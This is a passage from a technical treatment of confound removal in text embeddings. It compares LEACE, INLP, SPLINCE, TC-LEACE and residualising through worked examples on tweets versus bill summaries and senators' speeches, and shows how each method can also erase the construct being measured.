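A document's embedding scatters around its expected position, and the scatter is inversely proportional to the square root of the document's word count. A 25-word tweet therefore scatters four times as widely as a 400-word bill summary with the same topics. Equalising the means does not remove this difference in spread, which is a non-linear trace of source. Freyaldenhoven's theory does not extend to transformers, the neural networks behind current language models.

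### The construct must not lie along the deleted directions

Let a be the direction in which the construct moves the embedding and v the deleted direction, both of length one, with an angle θ between them. Then a · v = cos θ, and the projection turns a into a − cos θ · v. The squared length of what remains is

‖a − cos θ · v‖² = 1 − 2cos²θ + cos²θ = 1 − cos²θ = sin²θ

Projecting out the confound removes little of the construct when their directions overlap modestly. At a cosine of 0.3 between the two directions, the construct loses only 9% of its squared length, compared with 36% at 0.6 and 81% at 0.9.

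The loss matters because the projection shrinks the construct but not the noise. Suppose the construct has a variance of 1 along a and noise adds a variance of 1 in every direction. Ignoring the confound, the construct accounts for half the variance along a. After the projection, the best remaining direction has a construct variance of sin²θ and a noise variance of 1. The construct's share falls to 0.64/1.64 = 39% for a cosine of 0.6 and 0.19/1.19 = 16% for a cosine of 0.9. A regression can scale the weakened signal back up, but it scales the noise up too. K-means and cosine similarity don't rescale the signal, so they give the construct less weight.

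A researcher with labels for the construct can estimate a as a difference of group means and compute its cosine with v. Two random directions in 768 dimensions have a typical cosine of about 0.04, so a value of 0.3 is unlikely to arise by chance. If a model's embeddings concentrate in a few directions, unrelated attributes can overlap there, so this benchmark is somewhat too strict.

If the projection deletes several perpendicular directions u₁, u₂, …, the construct keeps 1 − (a · u₁)² − (a · u₂)² − … of its squared length. Deleting k of an embedding's d dimensions removes k/d of that squared length on average, even when the deleted directions are unrelated to the construct. In a 768-dimensional embedding, the 17 dimensions that LEACE deleted for part-of-speech tags would remove about 2% of an unrelated construct's squared length, and the 360 that INLP deleted would remove about 47%.

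The sin²θ formula holds for orthogonal projections. It applies to LEACE only in whitened coordinates, where LEACE's projection is orthogonal. In the original coordinates, LEACE can even lengthen distances. In the earlier two-dimensional example with noisy data, a construct shift of (0, 1) keeps 82% of its squared length when measured in whitened coordinates.

### The labels must be accurate and cover the confound

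Mean projection can still work when some labels are randomly wrong. Suppose the two groups are equal in size, and a tenth of the tweets are labelled "bill" and a tenth of the bills are labelled "tweet". The mean of the texts labelled "tweet" is then 0.9μ₁ + 0.1μ₀, the mean of those labelled "bill" is 0.1μ₁ + 0.9μ₀, and their difference is 0.8(μ₁ − μ₀). This difference is shorter than μ₁ − μ₀ but points the same way, so mean projection still removes the right direction if the sample is large enough.

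Labelling errors that depend on content are worse. If an automatic labeller mistakes short bill summaries about immigration for tweets, the average embedding of the texts labelled as tweets moves towards immigration. The estimated source direction then has an immigration component, and projecting it out weakens the immigration signal the researcher wants to track.

Even random error in the measure of a confound causes residualising to leave some of the confound behind. *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* (Tello Ayala, Perlis and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this point about medical models with a feature A, which has variance 1, and a noisy stand-in Q that correlates with it at 0.7. The best prediction of A from Q is 0.7Q, and subtracting it leaves A − 0.7Q, which has a variance of 0.51 and still accounts for 51% of the variation in A. If A were the formality of a text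 and Q a rough formality score, residualising on the score would leave about half of the variation in formality in place. A projection would delete the whole coordinate, because any non-zero covariance with the label is enough.

Labels can also be correct but too coarse. A projection fitted on tweets and bills removes only the direction that separates those two, so if the collection later gains press releases, they may still differ from both along another direction. A tweet written by a press office may also differ systematically from one that a senator typed on a phone, but if both are labeled "tweet", the labels can't be used to identify that difference.

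### The projection must delete few dimensions

LEACE, like any linear projection that achieves guardedness, must map every column of the cross-covariance matrix to zero. If those columns span the whole embedding space, only the zero matrix does this. LEACE adds the overall mean back, so every document ends up at the mean, which is the zero vector if the researcher centred the embeddings first. This guards the confound perfectly but makes the embeddings useless, because they are all identical.

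This can happen with ordinary labels. Removing authorship for 100 senators deletes up to 99 of 768 dimensions, which may be tolerable. Removing it for 1,000 authors would likely delete all 768.

The collapse is almost certain when the confound is itself an embedding. Suppose a researcher who wants to measure style embeds a plain paraphrase of every text, then erases from the text embeddings everything that the paraphrase embeddings can predict, using each paraphrase coordinate as a numerical label. If both embeddings have d dimensions, the cross-covariance is a d × d matrix. In a finite sample, chance alone makes nearly all of its entries non-zero, and the matrix is almost always invertible. Its columns therefore span the whole space, and erasure returns the same vector for every text.

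Tello Ayala and colleagues give a small example of this, with an embedding made of four independent factors. The second embedding contains one factor exactly, one with a correlation of 0.7, and two with a correlation of 0.3. The cross-covariance has full rank, so exact erasure deletes all four, although the last two each share only 9% of their variance with the second embedding. They propose whitening both embeddings, finding the directions in which the two correlate most, and deleting only those whose correlation exceeds a threshold. Any threshold between 0.3 and 0.7 deletes the first two factors and keeps the other two, but the result is no longer linearly guarded. Residualising on the second embedding also keeps 91% of the variance of each weakly correlated factor, but it leaves about half the variance of the factor with a correlation of 0.7.

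Freyaldenhoven's theorem implies a similar collapse for topic. In his model, a document's expected embedding depends only on its topic shares. Projecting out all the differences between topic centroids therefore gives every document the same expected embedding, leaving only noise from the particular words each author happened to use. Embeddings that fit this model can't measure ideology after topic is removed, unless ideology has its own vocabulary that the researcher hasn't counted as a topic. Transformer embeddings also reflect word order and context, so they may contain more than topic.

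The sample has to be large as well. The projection deletes the estimated confound direction, and the true direction always differs from it a little. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, estimate how much of the confound remains. They work in whitened coordinates, where documents within a group have a variance of about 1 in every direction. With n fitting documents, of which a share p are tweets, the error in the estimated difference between the means has a variance of about 1/(n p(1 − p)) in each coordinate. The projection removes the part of this error that lies along the estimated direction and leaves the other d − 1 coordinates. The gap that remains between the true means has a squared length of about

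(d − 1) / (n p(1 − p))

The remainder grows with d/n and does not depend on how strong the confound was, as long as it was strong relative to the error. He and colleagues also derive a rough upper limit on the AUROC a linear classifier could reach using the gap. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen tweet scores higher than a randomly chosen bill, so 0.5 is guessing. The table applies their formulas to 768-dimensional embeddings.

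| Fitting documents | Share of tweets | Squared gap that remains | Ceiling on AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 50% | 0.06 | 0.57 |
| 5,000 | 50% | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| 5,000 | 10% | 1.70 | 0.82 |

A real classifier does worse than the ceiling because it has to learn the direction of the gap from its own data. Still, a few thousand documents are not enough for a clean removal, especially if one group is small. Removal is hardest when there are many small groups. For example, with 20 texts per author, the error in each author's mean has a squared length of about 768/20 = 38 in the same units.

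### The evaluation must use new documents

After LEACE or full-rank mean projection, the groups have exactly equal means in the documents used for fitting. A logistic regression trained on those documents to predict the confound therefore learns to output a constant, whatever the embeddings contain. The projection guarantees this chance-level score, so the score is not evidence of a clean removal.

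He et al. tested LEACE on image embeddings from four vision models, using 85 pairs of face attributes. After LEACE, linear classifiers trained and tested on the images used to fit it had an AUROC of exactly 0.5 in every case. On new images, the average AUROC was 0.538 to 0.554 for linear classifiers, depending on the model, and 0.863 to 0.903 for small neural networks.

Fitting on the evaluation data can also distort the measurement of the construct. Snoek and colleagues predicted the gender of 217 people from brain scans while controlling for brain size, which is larger in men on average. They removed brain size from every measurement with a regression fitted on all 217 scans, then trained and tested a classifier by cross-validation, holding out a different part of the data in each round. The classifier did worse than chance in all analyses of one type of scan and in some analyses of the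 other.

This happened because the regression left the measurements less correlated with gender than chance would produce. If a measurement's correlation with gender is almost exactly zero over all the scans, a slight positive correlation in the training scans comes with a negative one in the held-out scans. The classifier learns the positive correlation and applies it to the held-out scans, where it is reversed. When Snoek and colleagues fitted the regression on the training scans alone in each round, the below-chance results disappeared. *How to remove or control confounds in predictive models* also recommends estimating the confound's effect on the training data only, then removing it from both the training and held-out data. The same reasoning applies to text, so the projection should also be fitted on the training data alone in each round.

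Instead of using regression, Snoek and colleagues also tried dropping scans until gender and brain size were almost uncorrelated. This raised accuracy, though it shrank the sample by 40 to 46%. In a simulated example, the classifier had misclassified 75% of the dropped cases and 20% of those that remained, so the procedure had mostly discarded cases that were hard to classify. Discarding documents to match tweets to bills could raise accuracy in the same way.

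Residualising can add information about the confound if the next step is a non-linear model, even when the residualising step is fitted only on training data. Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Confound-leakage*. As an extreme test, they used the prediction target itself as the confound, so successful removal should have left no linear relation between the features and the target. On data about a bank's customers, a small decision tree predicted who would take up a savings product with an AUROC of 0.75 before the removal and 0.98 after it. They then shuffled every feature, which destroyed any real relation to the target. The tree's AUROC was 0.52 on the shuffled features and 0.98 after they residualised them.

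Rounded values explain most of this. If a feature is always 0 or 1, with a mean of 0.50 in one group and 0.51 in the other, subtracting the group means turns its values into −0.50 and 0.50 in the first group and −0.51 and 0.49 in the second. The means are now equal, but each value now occurs in only one group, and a decision tree can pick out such tiny differences. Skewed features can produce a weaker version of the effect. Even when the confounds were only correlated with the target, at 0.2 to 0.8, Hamdan and colleagues found possible leakage in five of ten benchmark datasets.

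A projection cannot add label information to the embedding this way, because it moves each document without using the label. Text embeddings usually have finely graded coordinates, so the rounding mechanism is unlikely unless someone has compressed them to a few bits each.

But residualising can add information about the confound to finely graded embeddings. He and colleagues tested it on embeddings of 19,237 chest X-rays, where the confound was a chest tube and the construct was a collapsed lung. Among images with the same diagnosis, a neural network detected the tube with an AUROC of 0.877 before residualising and 0.944 after it. With embeddings from two other models, the AUROC rose by 0.066 and 0.142. About 88% of the images with a tube also showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without one, so much of the difference between the two groups' mean embeddings came from the diagnosis.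 Subtracting that difference pushed images with a tube away from images without one that had the same diagnosis.

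## What is lost when construct and confound are associated

Mislabelled documents and small samples tilt the estimated confound direction by accident. When the construct and confound are associated, the estimate tilts even with correct labels and an unlimited sample, because the construct also covaries with the confound label.

### A correlation of 0.6 between perpendicular axes

Suppose a political scientist wants to measure the conservatism of senators' speeches (the construct, Z) and treats formality as the confound, C. For simplicity, the embedding has only two coordinates, (C, Z), so the two attributes lie on perpendicular axes. Both have mean 0 and variance 1. Conservative speeches tend to be more formal, and the correlation between C and Z is 0.6.

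The cross-covariance of the embedding with C has two entries: the covariance of C with itself, which is 1, and the covariance of Z with C, which is 0.6. The projection therefore deletes the direction (1, 0.6), which lies 31 degrees off the formality axis. Only the perpendicular direction (−0.6, 1) survives, and each speech keeps a multiple of the score

S = Z − 0.6C

This score is uncorrelated with formality, as linear guardedness requires. Its covariance with Z is 1 − 0.36 = 0.64 and its variance is also 0.64, so its correlation with Z is 0.64/0.8 = 0.8. In general, if the construct and confound have correlation ρ, the score's correlation with the construct is √(1 − ρ²). This is 0.98 at ρ = 0.2, a negligible loss, but 0.44 at ρ = 0.9.

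The projection also introduces an error that the embedding did not have. Two equally conservative speeches had the same second coordinate before the projection, but afterwards the more formal one gets the lower score. With Z = 1, a speech with formality 1 scores 0.4 and one with formality −1 scores 1.6. The projection can also reverse the order of two speeches. A formal speech with Z = 1 and C = 1.5 scores 0.1, while a less conservative but casual one with Z = 0.5 and C = −0.5 scores 0.8. If both attributes are normally distributed, S puts 20% of pairs in the wrong order, and 36% when the correlation is 0.9.

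A researcher who knew that formality moves the embedding along (1, 0) could delete that axis and keep Z intact. The result would not be linearly guarded, because conservatism alone predicts formality with a correlation of 0.6. Deleting formality's effect on the embedding removes all linear information about formality only when construct and confound are uncorrelated. When they are associated, linear guardedness also requires deleting some information about the construct.

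No method can avoid this loss while keeping the score uncorrelated with formality. Z can be written as 0.6C + 0.8R, where R has variance 1 and is uncorrelated with C. A score uncorrelated with C can correlate with Z only through R, so its correlation with Z is at most 0.8. This limit holds for embeddings of any size and for scores from any model, including a neural network. Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, use the term interference for the damage that erasing one concept does to another, and they warn that interference cannot be low if the concepts are entangled.

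In a real embedding, construct and confound are not separate coordinates, but a researcher with labels for both can still calculate the loss in advance. Let s be the cross-covariance of the embedding with the confound, t its cross-covariance with the construct, and Σ the covariance matrix of the embedding. Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, define the predictive overlap of two concepts as

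(s · Σ⁻¹t)² / [(s · Σ⁻¹s)(t · Σ⁻¹t)]

This overlap is the squared cosine between s and t after whitening. LEACE projects orthogonally in whitened coordinates, so the overlap is also the share of the construct's linearly predictable variance that LEACE removes. In the example the overlap is 0.36, so 0.64 of that variance remains, which is the square of the correlation of 0.8. The overlap can be large because the attributes occur together in the documents or because the model encodes them along similar directions, and the formula does not distinguish between these causes.

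### Residualising by author

Authorship is a common confound because a writer's habits affect everything they write. Residualising by author subtracts each author's mean embedding, which also subtracts the author's mean on the construct.

For example, three speeches by one senator might score 2, 3 and 4 on a scale of conservatism, and three by another might score −4, −3 and −2. After the subtraction, both sets score −1, 0 and 1, so the second senator's least liberal speech has the same score as the first senator's most conservative one. The subtraction removes the difference between the senators, which made up 93% of the variance in conservatism. The remaining score has a correlation of 0.26 with the original, which is again √(1 − ρ²), where ρ² is now the share of the construct's variance that the author labels explain.

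Mean projection would remove even more. If the two senators differ only in ideology, the line joining their mean embeddings is the ideology axis, and projecting it out also removes the ideological differences among each senator's own speeches. Residualising keeps those differences, so it can be used to study change within an author, such as whether senators move to the right before a primary election, but not to rank the senators by ideology.

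Subtracting an author's mean removes more variation when the author has few texts. The estimated mean includes the text we subtract it from, so for an author with m texts, the subtraction removes a further 1/m of the within-author variation on average. If an author has only one text, its embedding becomes the overall mean, regardless of its content.

### Splitting the cross-covariance

When the construct and confound are categories rather than scales, the tilt splits into two parts. In the earlier example of tweets and bills, policy area is the construct and source is the confound. Half the documents are about immigration and half about farming. Tweets make up 80% of the immigration texts and 20% of the farming texts. As before, tweets are at 3 and bills at −3 on the first axis, and immigration is at 1 and farming at −1 on the second.

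The mean tweet is at (3, 0.6) and the mean bill at (−3, −0.6). The second coordinates differ only because a larger share of tweets than of bills is about immigration. If there are equally many tweets and bills, the cross-covariance with source is a quarter of the difference between the means, or (1.5, 0.3).

The law of total covariance, which He and colleagues apply to embeddings, separates what source does among texts on the same topic from what topic contributes:

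Cov(x, C) = (1 − q)k₀ + qk₁ + q(1 − q)(τ₁ − τ₀)(m₁ − m₀)

Here C is 1 for a tweet and 0 for a bill, and q is the share of documents about immigration. The strata are the two topics, immigration (1) and farming (0). Within each stratum, k is the cross-covariance between embedding and source, τ is the share of tweets, and m is the mean embedding. The terms with k₀ and k₁ form the within-stratum part, and the last term is the part that comes through the construct.

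In the example, k₀ and k₁ are both (0.96, 0), so the within-stratum part is (0.96, 0) and points exactly along the source axis. The mean embeddings of the two topics are (1.8, 1) and (−1.8, −1), which makes the construct-carried part

0.25 × 0.6 × (3.6, 2) = (0.54, 0.3)

The two parts add up to (1.5, 0.3). The tilt towards the topic axis comes entirely from the construct-carried part, which grows with the association (τ₁ − τ₀) and with the distance between the topics. A well-encoded construct therefore tilts the deleted direction more than a poorly encoded one.

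LEACE deletes the direction (1.5, 0.3) and maps a text at (x₁, x₂) to (0, x₂ − x₁/5). On the remaining axis, immigration tweets are at 0.4, immigration bills at 1.6, farming bills at −0.4 and farming tweets at −1.6. Tweets and bills now both average zero, but an immigration tweet is closer to a farming bill (0.8 away) than to an immigration bill (1.2 away). Anyone who knows a text's topic can also tell from its score, without error, whether it is a tweet or a bill.

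The association in the original collection also affects how the map scores new documents. If the researcher applies the map to a second collection in which tweets and bills cover the topics equally, the average tweet scores −0.6 and the average bill 0.6. The topics are 2 apart on this axis, so bills would wrongly appear much more concerned with immigration than tweets.

### Why the two kinds of guardedness conflict

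Global guardedness means that the embedding hides the source from a linear model across the whole collection, and within-stratum guardedness means that it does so among texts on the same topic. A researcher would like both in an embedding that still separates the topics, but He et al. prove that this is impossible whenever topic and source are associated.

Their proof applies the decomposition to the embeddings after erasure, marked with a prime:

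1. Global guardedness makes the left side, Cov(x′, C), zero.
2. Within-stratum guardedness makes k₀′ and k₁′ zero.
3. What remains is 0 = q(1 − q)(τ₁ − τ₀)(m₁′ − m₀′).
4. Both topics occur in the collection, so q(1 − q) is not zero. Topic and source are associated, so τ₁ − τ₀ is not zero either.
5. Hence m₁′ = m₀′. The topics have the same mean embedding, and a linear model cannot tell them apart.

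The argument does not depend on the erasure method, so it covers non-linear maps as well as projections. He and colleagues show that even if an eraser meets the stricter goal of making the embedding completely independent of the confound, any score that still reflects the construct must depend on the confound within at least one stratum. A version of the same conflict arises in fair classification. If an outcome is more common in one group and a classifier's scores are informative, the scores cannot be independent of the protected attribute both overall and among people with the same true outcome.

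When topic and source are not associated, the two guarantees are compatible, but LEACE still does not ensure the within-stratum one. With two sources, it deletes a single direction, a weighted average of k₀ and k₁. If source moves immigration texts along one direction and farming texts along another, deleting the average cannot remove both, so source stays linearly detectable within at least one topic. In an extreme case, a coordinate is 1 for immigration bills and farming tweets and 0 for immigration tweets and farming bills. If all four groups are equally large, the coordinate averages 0.5 in each source, so LEACE leaves it unchanged, even though the coordinate identifies the source of every text whose topic is known.

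### How much ranking accuracy the construct loses

He and colleagues also derive how global guardedness changes a linear score's AUROC for telling immigration texts from farming texts.

Suppose that before erasure the score separates the topics by Δ standard deviations within each source, and that texts on the same topic score the same on average in both. Let β be the share of immigration texts among tweets minus their share among bills. The average tweet then scores βΔ higher than the average bill because more tweets are about immigration. Global guardedness requires equal averages, so erasure has to lower every tweet by βΔ relative to every bill. In the example above, β is 0.6 and the topics are 2 apart within each source after LEACE. An immigration tweet scores 0.4 and an immigration bill 1.6, a shift of 1.2 = 0.6 × 2.

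The shift does not affect comparisons between two tweets or between two bills. It affects comparisons across sources in opposite ways:

- An immigration tweet against a farming bill follows the association, and the distance between their mean scores shrinks to (1 − β)Δ.
- An immigration bill against a farming tweet runs against it, and the distance grows to (1 + β)Δ.

If scores are normally distributed with the same variance in all four groups, the AUROC for a distance of D standard deviations is Φ(D/√2), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. An AUROC of 0.90 within each source corresponds to Δ/√2 = 1.28. For β take 0.77, the association between chest tubes and collapsed lungs in the X-ray data. The pairs that follow the association fall to

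Φ(0.23 × 1.28) = Φ(0.29) ≈ 0.62

and the reverse pairs rise to Φ(1.77 × 1.28) = Φ(2.27) ≈ 0.99.

The gain does not offset the loss because the association makes the reverse pairs rare. The table shows the formula's results for a collection with equal numbers of tweets and bills and equal numbers of texts on each topic, starting from an AUROC of 0.90 for every kind of pair.

| Association β | Pairs that follow the association | Reverse pairs | Share of reverse pairs | All pairs |
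|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 16% | 0.89 |
| 0.4 | 0.78 | 0.96 | 9% | 0.85 |
| 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.98 | 4% | 0.77 |
| 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.99 | 1% | 0.68 |
| 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.3% | 0.59 |

Projection causes a modest loss in overall performance when the association between construct and confound is at most about 0.4. Above that, performance drops quickly, and at 0.9 it is not far above chance.

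The formula assumes that erasure changes only the offset between sources. A projection can also remove some of the separation within each source, which makes the real loss larger. Erasure can also satisfy guardedness by separating the topics less in the source where immigration is more common, but this damages the score too. Whatever the distributions, the shift must equal π₀d₀ − π₁d₁, where d is the distance between the topics, π is the share of immigration texts, and the subscripts 1 and 0 denote tweets and bills. The shift depends only on quantities that a researcher can measure on the raw embeddings, so they can estimate the loss before deleting anything.

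### Restoring the construct's covariance: SPLINCE

One response is to keep global guardedness while preserving as much of the construct as possible. SPLINCE (Holstege and colleagues) does this by adding a constraint to the LEACE problem that the erased embedding must keep exactly its original covariance with the construct.

For one confound label and one construct label, the solution has the same form as LEACE:

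r(x) = x − s [w′ · (x − μ)] / (w′ · s)

LEACE and SPLINCE differ only in their weights. LEACE uses w = Σ⁻¹s, and SPLINCE uses w′ = Σ⁻¹(s − λt), with λ chosen so that w′ · t = 0. The score w′ · x is then uncorrelated with the construct, so moving the embeddings according to this score cannot change their covariance with the construct. A solution exists only if s and t are not parallel.

In the speech example, w′ is proportional to (1, −0.6), and SPLINCE maps (C, Z) to (0.94, 1.56) × (Z − 0.6C). The second coordinate has a covariance of 1 with conservatism, as in the raw embedding, whereas LEACE reduces it to 0.64. But its correlation with conservatism is still 0.8, because SPLINCE scales up the error along with the score. Among equally conservative speeches, one more unit of formality lowers the second coordinate by 0.94, compared with 0.6 after LEACE.

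Relative to LEACE, SPLINCE stretches this coordinate by a factor of 1/(1 − ρ²), which rises steeply with the correlation ρ, from 1.6 at ρ = 0.6 to 5.3 at ρ = 0.9. SPLINCE also changes the embedding more overall. At ρ = 0.6, the mean squared change is 2.13, compared with 1.36 under LEACE.

SPLINCE also preserves the part of the embeddings' covariance with the construct that is due to the confound. In the tweets-and-bills example, the mean immigration text is at (1.8, 1), and its first coordinate is 1.8 only because most immigration texts are tweets. To keep this mean fixed while equalising the sources, SPLINCE moves immigration tweets to (1.13, 0.63) and immigration bills to (4.5, 2.5). The bills end up further toward the tweet side of the source axis than any tweet was originally.

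### When the range of a projection matters

SPLINCE and LEACE have the same kernel but different ranges, so Holstege and colleagues' theorem on linear models refitted without regularisation applies to both, provided that the best-fitting model is unique.

Let P and P′ be two projections with the same kernel. The vector x − P′x lies in the kernel of P′, which is also the kernel of P, so P maps it to zero. Therefore Px = PP′x, and we can compute Px from P′x. By symmetry, we can also compute P′x from Px. A linear model with weights θ on Px makes the same predictions as a model with weights Pᵀθ on P′x. Linear models on the two projections therefore have the same set of possible predictions, and fitting picks the best of them in either case.

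SPLINCE cannot recover what LEACE lost when a linear classifier is refitted. Px = PP′x also implies that the two outputs contain exactly the same information, so even a neural network could in principle learn the same function from either. Trained networks may still differ slightly, since training starts from random weights and rarely finds the best ones. In Pont and Garth's benchmarks, the two methods had the same worst-group accuracy on three of four datasets and differed by half a point on the fourth.

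The range matters when the next step depends on distances or on the size of the weights. If the speech embedding had a third coordinate with variance 1, unrelated to formality or conservatism, the surviving score S would account for 32% of the total variance after the orthogonal projection, 39% after LEACE and 68% after SPLINCE. K-means would therefore group speeches mainly by S after SPLINCE and mainly by the unrelated coordinate after the other two. A penalty on large weights would also shrink the construct's contribution more when S has a smaller range, because predicting from S then takes larger weights.

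The range also matters if nobody refits the model that reads the embedding. The later layers of a language model were trained on the original representations, and a map that keeps the construct at its usual scale disrupts those layers less. Finally, when there are fewer documents than dimensions, as in a study that embeds a few hundred speeches in 768 dimensions, unregularised least squares has many equally good solutions. The theorem then does not apply, and the result depends on which solution the software returns.

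### Removing only what varies within strata: TC-LEACE

The alternative is to give up global guardedness. Task-Conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE), which He and colleagues propose, deletes the within-stratum vectors k₀ and k₁ and keeps the construct-carried part. It is ordinary LEACE with one label per stratum, equal to the confound minus its stratum average for documents in the stratum and zero for all others.

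In the tweets-and-bills example, both vectors lie along the source axis. TC-LEACE replaces each text's source coordinate with the best linear prediction of that coordinate from the topic coordinate, so (x₁, x₂) becomes (1.8x₂, x₂). The table compares the resulting positions.

| Text | Share of documents | Raw | LEACE | SPLINCE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration tweet | 40% | (3, 1) | (0, 0.4) | (1.13, 0.63) | (1.8, 1) |
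| Immigration bill | 10% | (−3, 1) | (0, 1.6) | (4.5, 2.5) | (1.8, 1) |
| Farming tweet | 10% | (3, −1) | (0, −1.6) | (−4.5, −2.5) | (−1.8, −1) |
| Farming bill | 40% | (−3, −1) | (0, −0.4) | (−1.13, −0.63) | (−1.8, −1) |

Only TC-LEACE puts all texts on the same topic at the same position. Residualising by source would give the same positions as LEACE here, because the first coordinate identifies the source exactly.

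After TC-LEACE, the confound can still be partly predicted from the embedding, as the same table shows. An embedding at (1.8, 1) comes from a text about immigration, which has an 80% chance of being a tweet. More generally, the construct alone predicts the confound with an AUROC of 0.5 + |β|/2, and no classifier can do better if the embedding reveals nothing more about the confound than the construct does. So in this example, TC-LEACE can have worked even if a source classifier still reaches an AUROC of 0.8. The useful test is whether source remains predictable among texts on the same topic. The remaining association is harmless for measuring policy area, since it reflects what the documents are about, but it may be unacceptable for a privacy application that must hide the confound itself.

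TC-LEACE is more demanding to fit than LEACE because it needs documents labeled for both construct and confound, although the fitted map can transform new documents without either label. With K strata and n confound groups, TC-LEACE deletes up to K(n − 1) dimensions. That is at most 20 dimensions for two sources and 20 policy areas, but it could be 425 for 18 languages and 25 policy areas, more than half of a 768-dimensional embedding.

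The confound direction also has to be estimated separately in each stratum, so the squared gap left by sampling error, (d − 1)/(np(1 − p)), now depends on the stratum's own n and p. For a policy area with 500 documents, of which 10% are tweets, the squared gap is about 17, large enough for a near-perfect linear classifier if someone could find the gap's direction. A researcher who believes that source affects all topics alike can pool the strata and delete only the average within-stratum vector, (1 − q)k₀ + qk₁. This uses all the documents to estimate one direction, but leaves source detectable wherever its effect differs by topic.

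The strata must also be as fine as the distinctions the researcher wants to keep. Suppose that within immigration, tweets are mostly about border security and bills mostly about visas. The difference between immigration tweets and immigration bills then includes the difference between border security and visas, so TC-LEACE fitted on broad policy areas deletes part of the latter. To protect a distinction, the researcher needs labels for it, which the embedding was supposed to provide in many measurement projects.

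## Experiments that set the association by design

In theory, a projection removes more of the construct the more strongly the construct and confound are associated. Researchers test this on real documents by discarding some until the construct and confound labels agree at a chosen rate. They then fit the projection on this skewed sample and measure how much of the construct remains, often on a test set where the labels are unrelated.

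### Why a classifier for the confound also uses the construct

INLP removes from the embeddings the direction of the weights of a classifier that predicts the confound. The neuroimaging example showed that correlated noise can turn these weights away from the confound direction. In *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved that the construct can also turn the weights away from that direction, even when the confound's own features identify every document's group without error.

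Their lemma assumes favourable conditions. One block of coordinates carries the construct, another carries the confound, and the confound block alone separates the confound groups perfectly. The classifier maximises its margin, the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest documents, as a support vector machine does. Logistic regression approaches the same solution on perfectly separable data if it trains for long enough.

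A few documents lie closest to the boundary of the best classifier that uses only the confound block. If the construct block also happens to separate these documents by confound group, a small weight on the construct moves the boundary away from all of them. Other documents may end up closer to the boundary, but they were far enough away that the margin still grows. Training therefore produces a classifier that uses the construct, even though this doesn't improve accuracy.

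For example, let the first axis encode source and the second topic, with immigration positive and farming negative. Half the tweets are about immigration, at (1, 1), and half are about farming, at (3, −1). Half the bills are about farming, at (−1, −1), and half are about immigration, at (−3, 1). The first coordinate alone identifies the source, with the nearest texts at a distance of 1 from the boundary. Weights of (1, 1) increase that distance to 1.41, the maximum. INLP therefore deletes the direction (1, 1), halfway between the source and topic axes. A new immigration tweet at (2, 1) moves to (0.5, −0.5), and a topic classifier that uses only the second coordinate labels it as farming.

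Topic and source are not associated in this example, since half the texts from each source are about immigration. The tweets average (2, 0) and the bills (−2, 0), so mean projection would delete exactly the source axis. The tilt comes entirely from the few texts nearest the boundary.

Kumar and colleagues also prove that later rounds of INLP cannot repair the damage. The first round mixes construct and confound in the remaining coordinates. Each later round shortens the embeddings, and enough rounds reduce them to zero. *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* (2023) describes the same problem in networks trained on skewed data, where a classifier for the unwanted label also uses features of the main task.

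### Handing INLP a classifier that ignores the confound

To show that INLP itself causes the damage, Kumar and colleagues first trained each classifier to predict the construct from documents that all had the same confound value. In MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, the construct is whether the second sentence contradicts the first, and the confound is the presence of negation words such as "nobody". A classifier trained only on pairs with negation words, or only on pairs without them, cannot improve by detecting negation. If INLP then removes only negation, the classifier's accuracy should stay the same.

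They kept the classifier fixed and varied the share of documents in which the two labels agree, from 0.5 (no association) up. Three of the datasets contain real text, which they embedded with the language model RoBERTa after training it further on each dataset. The fourth is synthetic, and its embeddings are sums of GloVe word vectors.

| Dataset | Construct | Confound | Accuracy after INLP |
|---|---|---|---|
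| Synthetic text | Whether a sentence contains a number word | Sentence length | 50% at every level of association, including none |
| MultiNLI | Contradiction | Negation words | Random guessing at every non-zero association |
| Twitter-PAN16 | Whether a tweet mentions another user | Author's gender | Under 60% when associated |
| Twitter-AAE | Sentiment | Author's race | Under 60% when associated |

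On the synthetic text, accuracy collapsed sooner when the association was stronger, but it collapsed even with no association. The fixed classifier may exaggerate the loss, because after a projection mixes the coordinates, some information about the construct can survive in directions that the classifier does not use.

The usual safeguard is to stop INLP when accuracy on the construct begins to fall. On the synthetic text, this made the classifier more sensitive to sentence length. When the labels agreed in 80% of sentences, accuracy began to drop in the seventh round. By then, changing only a sentence's length shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25%, although the classifier had ignored length before INLP.

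Researchers cannot change an author's gender in a tweet as easily as the length of a sentence, so Kumar and colleagues propose a score for real data. They take the documents that run against the association, such as contradictions without negation words, and compare the classifier's accuracy on them with that of a clean classifier:

spuriousness = |1 − accuracy of the classifier / accuracy of the clean classifier|

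If the clean classifier is right on 80% of these documents and the classifier under test on 60%, the score is 0.25. On the synthetic text, the score correlated at 0.83 with the effect of changing sentence length.

They recommend testing any removal method on a clean classifier, meaning one that does not depend on the confound. A sound method should not make the classifier start depending on it. Adversarial training, which trains the embedding to defeat a confound classifier, also failed this test on MultiNLI.

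The result also undermines amnesic probing, in which researchers remove a property from a language model's representations and treat a drop in performance as evidence that the model used it. INLP lowered performance even when the classifier did not use the removed property. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) replaces INLP with methods that remove less information beyond the target property.

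### The same kind of test with a closed-form projection

Experiments on tweets separate INLP's own failures from the effect of the association between construct and confound. Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP with a design in which the construct is sentiment and the confound is whether a tweet's author belongs to the African American English or the Standard American English group. The dataset infers this label from the demographics of the author's neighbourhood. A share of 0.8 means that 80% of the positive tweets and 20% of the negative ones come from the African American English group.

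Shao and colleagues ran INLP and SAL, their own method, on such samples, using embeddings from DeepMoji, a network trained on tweets with emojis. Unlike Kumar and colleagues, they retrained the sentiment classifier after the removal. They fitted the projection first with all the group labels and then with only 5,000, and tested the classifier on tweets balanced for sentiment and group. The table gives sentiment accuracy, with SAL removing two directions.

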